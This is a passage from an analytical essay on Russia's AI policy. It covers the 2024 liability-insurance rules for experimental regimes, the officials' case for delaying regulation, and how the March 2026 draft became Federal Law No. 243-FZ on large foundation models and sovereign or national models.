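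In the summer of 2024, a year after Parshin's arrest, parliament passed a government bill that was narrower than the senators had suggested. It amended the law on experimental legal regimes to require AI developers working in a regime to insure their liability for harm to life, health or property, according to lifeinsurance.kz's *Law on insurance of risks from the AI technology use adopted*. Each regime's programme sets the terms of cover, such as the minimum sum insured. When AI harms someone in a regime, officials must also set up a commission to establish the circumstances, including any technical defects and mistakes by developers or users.

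The commission may be as useful to a victim as the insurance policy, because it can obtain evidence that she could not get alone. Insurance by itself does not settle who was liable. The insurer pays when its client owes compensation, so it has a financial reason to argue that the client owes nothing.

In its 2020 concept, the government envisioned insurance replacing some permits. Under the 2024 law, a developer needs both an experimental legal regime and an insurance policy.

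### Cost, insurability and the people left out

Compulsory insurance costs a startup more, relative to its size, than it costs Yandex or Sberbank. A high minimum insured sum may keep small firms out of the regimes, which the government created partly to help firms innovate, but a low one would not fully compensate the victims of a serious accident. It is probably best to set the minimum separately for each programme, since a crop-spraying drone and a forty-tonne truck pose different levels of risk to people.

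The more difficult objection, which the government partly foresaw in 2020, is that insurers have too few past accidents to know what to charge. Chernyshenko thought Russia's gradual introduction of AI was an advantage because companies would have time to accumulate a "critical mass of incidents" and learn how to respond. The regimes could supply insurers with data in the same way. But he also told Kommersant in the same interview that AI systems scale, so any error in one reaches its users. This is a problem for insurers, who rely on most clients not having accidents at the same time. Unlike human drivers, who make different mistakes, a thousand trucks running the same faulty update may all make the same one.

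AI liability can be insured, though. In 2025 the British insurer Chaucer and the Canadian company Armilla AI introduced a liability policy for AI systems, which the law firm KKMP describes as part of a trend abroad towards specialised cover. The policy pays out, among other things, when a system produces false or misleading results. If insurers can cover a chatbot's false answers, they could presumably also cover delivery robots, at some price.

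The largest gap in protection is between people harmed inside an experimental regime and everyone else. A pedestrian hit by a robot in an official experiment can turn to an insurer and a commission of inquiry. A company that can sell its AI product without an exemption from the law needs no regime, and the 2024 amendments do not require it to carry insurance. Most chatbots, hiring tools and credit-scoring systems need no such exemption. Even within a regime, the compulsory insurance covers only harm to life, health and property, so it would not compensate an applicant whom a biased system turned down for a job. When a regime succeeds and its exemption becomes general law, the duty to insure ends with the experiment unless lawmakers write it into the new rules.

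Elena Suragina of the telecoms company MTS gave the best reason for closing this gap when she said that people who are harmed should know that the developer, the seller or the state will support them. Her argument was about trust in the technology, and it applies equally to products on general sale and those in experiments.

### Liability in the 2026 bill

The ministry's draft framework law of March 2026 (the 2026 bill) would apply beyond the experimental regimes. According to KKMP, it is the first federal text to define the roles in AI: model developer, system operator, service owner and user. Each would have its own list of duties. A firm that connects to someone else's model, or builds its own filters, prompts or interface on top of it, would be an operator. If it gives outside users access, it would also be a service owner.

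So a private clinic that offers patients a symptom checker built on a large company's model would hold two roles at once, without having trained anything. Listing a clinic's duties in law could help a patient, because she could point to the one it neglected, and the clinic would find it harder to prove that it was not at fault. It is less clear how the clinic can answer for a model whose training data it has never seen. A list of roles also doesn't settle how a court should divide damages when two parties have failed in their duties. Unless the final law does, the clinic and its supplier, which is likely to have better lawyers, will have to settle this in their contract.

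mv.legal's *Russia Unveils New AI Bill* includes liability among the main subjects of the draft, and www1.ru's *The Ministry of Digital Development has published a draft law* (2026) singles out liability for deepfakes, realistic fake images, video or audio of people. Deepfakes are an easier case than most, because someone usually made the fake on purpose. The March draft set 1 September 2027 as the date of entry into force.

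## Why did Parshin oppose restrictive AI laws, and has Russia avoided them?

Parshin is not known to have said anything in public about AI legislation. He may well have opposed restrictive legislation, meaning binding law that bans, licenses or burdens AI in advance, since the government he served did. His published remarks don't show whether he objected to all AI law or only to early or broad law, or whether he thought any risk would justify a ban. The arguments against restrictions must therefore be taken from other officials. One of his opinions about foreign competition is relevant to what Russia eventually did.

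Russia passed no general AI law while Parshin was in office or in the three years after he left. In July 2026 it adopted Federal Law No. 243-FZ, a much reduced version of the bill the ministry had published in March. The law imposes few requirements on most AI companies, but it lets the government reserve parts of the economy for Russian models.

### The case for waiting

Russian officials have seldom set out their reasoning in one place. Pieced together from the 2020 concept and later statements, it goes roughly like this:

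1. AI is changing quickly, and lawmakers don't yet know which harms will matter most.
2. Restrictions based on guesses will block useful products along with harmful ones.
3. In the meantime, codes of ethics, experimental legal regimes and existing law can deal with most problems.
4. Parliament can add restrictions later and lose little by the delay.
5. So the state should restrict AI now only where the risk is already high.

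Dmitry Grigorenko, a deputy prime minister, said in February 2025 that the government did not think it was time to start by regulating the development and use of AI. www1.ru reported that there would be no AI legislation for two years. The government reasoned that early restrictions might slow the technology down and that Russia should first watch what other countries did. It also acknowledged that a state can regulate too late.

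The weak point in the argument for waiting is the assumption that delay does little harm. People notice when a chatbot gives bad cooking advice, and the developer can fix it, but few will complain when a lender's system refuses them for reasons they never learn, so parliament may wait indefinitely for evidence that it should act. A technology also becomes harder to restrict once hospitals and banks depend on it. But bad statutes are hard to repeal too, and the March 2026 bill's troubles suggest that the officials were right to worry about getting the law wrong.

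### The critics wanted a law, but what kind?

Alexander Khinshtein called for a separate AI law in April 2024, but his position was closer to the government's than this suggests. Interfax paraphrased him as wanting the law to regulate AI "without hampering its development", and he expected the Duma to debate it as part of its work on a Digital Code. He complained that existing statutes barely mentioned AI, which a new law could address without banning anything.

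Vyacheslav Volodin, the Duma's speaker, sounded stricter two months later. He told parliamentarians from the Collective Security Treaty Organization, a Russian-led military alliance, that civilian AI "should be regulated and controlled", according to Interfax's *Russian State Duma speaker calls for regulating AI in civilian sector* (2024). The risks he listed included cyber fraud, drawing citizens into illegal activity and interference with national security. These are serious, but most involve people who are already breaking the law. Russian licensing rules would not stop a fraudster who clones a voice with a foreign model. Volodin's examples therefore support better policing at least as much as new duties for developers.

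Among legal scholars, A. V. Popova wanted principles for AI in Russia's legal codes, while Kharitonova thought even that was premature. Her position is stricter and harder to defend than that of the government, which never ruled out general principles. A statutory principle that a human must answer for an AI system's decisions would not stop any product from reaching the market, and it would give judges a basis for their rulings, though they would have to work out what it meant case by case.

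### From "not now" to a bill

In August 2025 the ministry was still working on principles, and its draft concept for AI regulation until 2030 contained no specific legislative proposals, according to PLUSworld's *Draft development concept 2030 prepared to regulate relations in AI technologies* (2025). The draft called for a human-oriented approach, trust in technology, technological sovereignty, respect for people's autonomy and free will, and a ban on harming people. It also called for preventing the "anthropomorphization" of technology, that is, treating machines as if they were human. The ministry planned to consult the industries that use AI and then send the draft to other departments for approval, www1.ru reported.

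By February 2026 the government was drafting a framework law. Grigorenko's office promised a "flexible" one, according to Business Magazine's *Russian Government to Introduce Soft Regulation for Artificial Intelligence Market* (2026). It would mainly restrict AI in areas where mistakes are most dangerous to citizens, such as health care, education, the courts and public safety. Commercial companies would face no new requirements for now. The plan was close to the 2020 concept, which also allowed restrictions where the risk was high.

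The bill that the ministry published on 18 March went much further. It covered the development, introduction and use of AI in general (Soloviova, *Draft Law on AI Technology Regulation*, 2026). Operators would have had to test their systems for uses that could break Russian law (Digital Watch, *Russia advances draft AI regulation framework*, 2026). For a general chatbot, this testing would be close to endless, since almost any capable model can help somebody do something illegal. The bill also required labels on everything that neural networks generate and proposed limits on foreign models in medicine, public administration and critical infrastructure (www1.ru, 2026).

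After businesses objected, the government in May dropped the limits on what data developers could use for training, according to National Capital's *Government Policy in Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Presidential Council for the Codification and Enhancement of Civil Legislation, which advises on changes to civil law, made the more basic objection that parts of the bill contradicted the Civil Code and undermined copyright, according to Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). By late June the government had cut the text to 13 articles and changed the title to refer to "supporting" AI instead of regulating it. These changes weakened the bill, as the headline of www1.ru's *AI Law "Lost its Teeth"* (2026) suggests.

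| | March 2026 bill | Law signed in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | AI in general | Large, general-purpose models |
| Labels on AI content | Compulsory | Optional for users, though providers and big platforms must offer them |
| Categories of approved model | Sovereign, national and trusted | Sovereign and national |
| Foreign components in a national model | Not allowed | Allowed under an open-source licence |
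| Cross-border AI | A ban | No ban, but the government may reserve some uses for Russian models |
| Liability for harm from AI | Included | Removed |
| Start date | 1 September 2027 | 1 September 2026, with most company duties from 1 March 2027 |

The government submitted the new text on 25 June, and the Duma passed it in its final reading thirteen days later, on 8 July. The upper house approved it on 17 July and Putin signed it on 26 July. The government had spent six years warning against hasty regulation, but this schedule left little time for anyone to object to the rewritten version.

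It had also been only seventeen months since Grigorenko's statement. But most of the duties on companies begin on 1 March 2027, so businesses will have had their two years without them, almost to the day.

### Which systems the law covers

The law defines AI broadly, as a set of technologies that imitates human cognitive functions and gets results comparable to a person's or better. But nearly all of its rules concern "large foundation models". According to Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026), a model counts only if it meets all three of these conditions:

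- it serves as a basis for creating and refining other software;
- it has at least one billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets;
- it can do a large number of different tasks.

Denuo notes that the large models businesses use today start at about three billion parameters, so the threshold is low enough to cover practically every modern chatbot. A program that only reads X-rays does not qualify, because it performs a single task. Most systems that score borrowers or rank job applicants are excluded for the same reason.

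The government had promised in February to concentrate on sensitive uses, so it is odd that it ended up with a test based on size and versatility. The law covers a chatbot that writes poems but not a narrow program that helps decide who gets a mortgage. Size can be a reasonable proxy for risk if the worry is misuse of very capable models, but one billion parameters is far too low a threshold for that. The threshold makes more sense as a way to choose which industry the state supports.

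The light approach of the 2020 concept is unchanged for companies outside the threshold. The concept's advice against a single definition of AI expired in 2024, so the new definition does not contradict it. The ethics code, which applies where legislation does not, also still covers most of what it did before.

### What companies must do

A company that offers a large model without seeking any special status has two main duties from March 2027. It must tell users who owns the rights to what the model generates and on what terms they can use it. It must also let them add a notice to audio and visual material saying that they made it with AI.

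Large platforms have to offer the same option when people post. The rule applies to sites and apps where users create personal pages and share information, if the sites and apps carry advertising aimed at Russian consumers, use Russian or another language of Russia's peoples, and have more than 500,000 Russian users a day. Users can leave the label off.

An optional label is very weak protection against deception, because the people with the most to hide are the least likely to use it. A compulsory label would have had some of the same trouble, since swindlers would have ignored it while every honest designer who retouched a photo with AI complied. But it would have given platforms a reason to look for unlabelled fakes, and this law gives them none. The change from the March bill clearly favours industry over audiences and fits well within the government's old policy.

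Developers who want sovereign or national status for their models have additional duties. They must secure the model, write rules for its use, updating and retirement, and keep documentation good enough for someone to assess its safety. The law does not list the required security measures. sl.legal's *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026) says that companies that break the law will be liable, but that the authorities have not yet introduced specific penalties. Until they do, much of the law will work rather like the ethics code, although the state can add fines whenever it chooses.

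The duties that the law firms describe include nothing for people whom an AI system has treated badly. They do not include Senator Andrey Turchak's 2021 idea that people should be able to appeal an automated decision to a human.

### Russian and foreign models

The law's most restrictive part lets the government decide that only sovereign or national models are allowed in certain cases. Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026) gives government information systems as an example of the "sensitive" areas where this could apply.

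Both kinds of model must come from a company in which the Russian state, or a Russian citizen with no other nationality, directly or indirectly holds more than half the votes. The company must process requests and store data in Russian-owned data centres inside Russia. The model must also pass a check that it complies with Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values".

A sovereign model must be entirely Russian, and its developer must be able to reproduce the whole development process, including training. A national model can contain foreign open-source components, including whole models.

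Suppose a clinic wants a chatbot to answer patients' questions, and the government has reserved medicine for Russian models. The clinic could not use an American model that runs on servers abroad. It could perhaps use a version of Qwen, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, if a Russian firm had trained it further and obtained national status for it. If the clinic had unmodified Qwen running on a server in Russia by 1 March 2027, it could keep using it until 1 September 2032.

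It is unclear how much the Russian firm would have to change. The law requires a Russian developer to determine the model's essential characteristics, such as its structure and parameters, but Alibaba designed Qwen's structure. If officials read the requirement strictly, hardly any adapted model will qualify, but if they read it loosely, a few days of extra training may be enough to make a Chinese model count as a Russian national one.

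Some of this is reasonable on security grounds. A foreign company can cut off its service or read what officials type into it, and the 2020 concept already barred technology that clearly threatened defence or state security. But an open model on a Russian server avoids both problems, whoever first trained it. To justify a rule about nationality as well, the government would need to point to another risk, such as hidden behaviour that the foreign developer had trained into the model. That would be much easier to justify for a military archive than for a school.

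The check on values is harder to reconcile with the earlier policy. Officials cannot justify it by weighing harm against benefit, as set out in the 2020 concept, because a departure from traditional values is not a harm whose probability anyone can estimate. Grigorenko said it was important "to give Russian AI its own color" so as to encourage its use in critical fields. In practice, the check works as a content-based licence for any developer who wants to sell to a reserved sector.

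Parshin's 2021 warning against closing the Russian market was about digital products in general, and he favoured some import substitution, so he might have accepted a few reserved uses. But his argument about weak competition applies to them, because a company that is sure of its government customers has less reason to keep up with the best foreign models. The national category reduces this danger somewhat, since smaller Russian firms can build on free foreign models and compete with companies like Sberbank that can afford to train their own. Reserving only a handful of state systems should have little effect on competition, but adding medicine, education and finance would do much of what he warned against.

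### Training data and the security services

The law loosens one existing restriction on developers. Those who build sovereign or national models may train them on copyrighted works without the owner's permission if they obtained a copy lawfully or the work is openly available without technical barriers. The law doesn't mention payment, and Denuo assumes that developers won't have to pay. This continues the 2020 policy of making data easier to get, but it disadvantages writers and artists. Developers still need a legal basis for using personal data, even if it is on an open website.

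Special federal laws or presidential acts may set different rules for AI in defence, state security, policing, counterterrorism and several other fields, including public administration. Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice (2026) points out that the law also does not directly address AI in criminal proceedings, so general statutes not written with AI in mind continue to apply. An error by a police AI system can get someone detained, so it is strange to postpone rules for this area. A president can issue a decree faster than parliament can pass a law, but the public may have less chance to debate it.

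### The ministry's new powers

When Parshin was a deputy minister at another ministry, the Ministry of Economic Development led on AI. The bill that the Duma approved in its first reading instead named Parshin's former ministry as the authorised body for AI, according to the Moskva news agency. A draft government resolution would make that ministry the main regulator, sl.legal reported in August.

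Its influence will come largely through secondary rules. The law leaves the government to decide how a model gets its status, how officials check it and which sectors to reserve. CNews reported that the ministry wrote a package of these rules with industry representatives and put it out for public discussion on 27 November 2026. Under the proposals, Russian companies would have to create national models and train them in Russia, but could draw on foreign open models.

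Involving the industry makes sense because officials are unlikely to know what it takes to retrain a model. But the companies with the best chance of sovereign status gain the most from a long list of reserved sectors and a strict definition of "national". The ministry is supposed to help the Russian IT industry grow, so it may not restrain them. Customers who would have to give up better or cheaper foreign models have more reason to object, but some are state bodies that may prefer to stay silent.

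Parliament could still change the law itself. On the day the Duma passed it, Volodin said deputies would have to revisit its main provisions before the end of the year.
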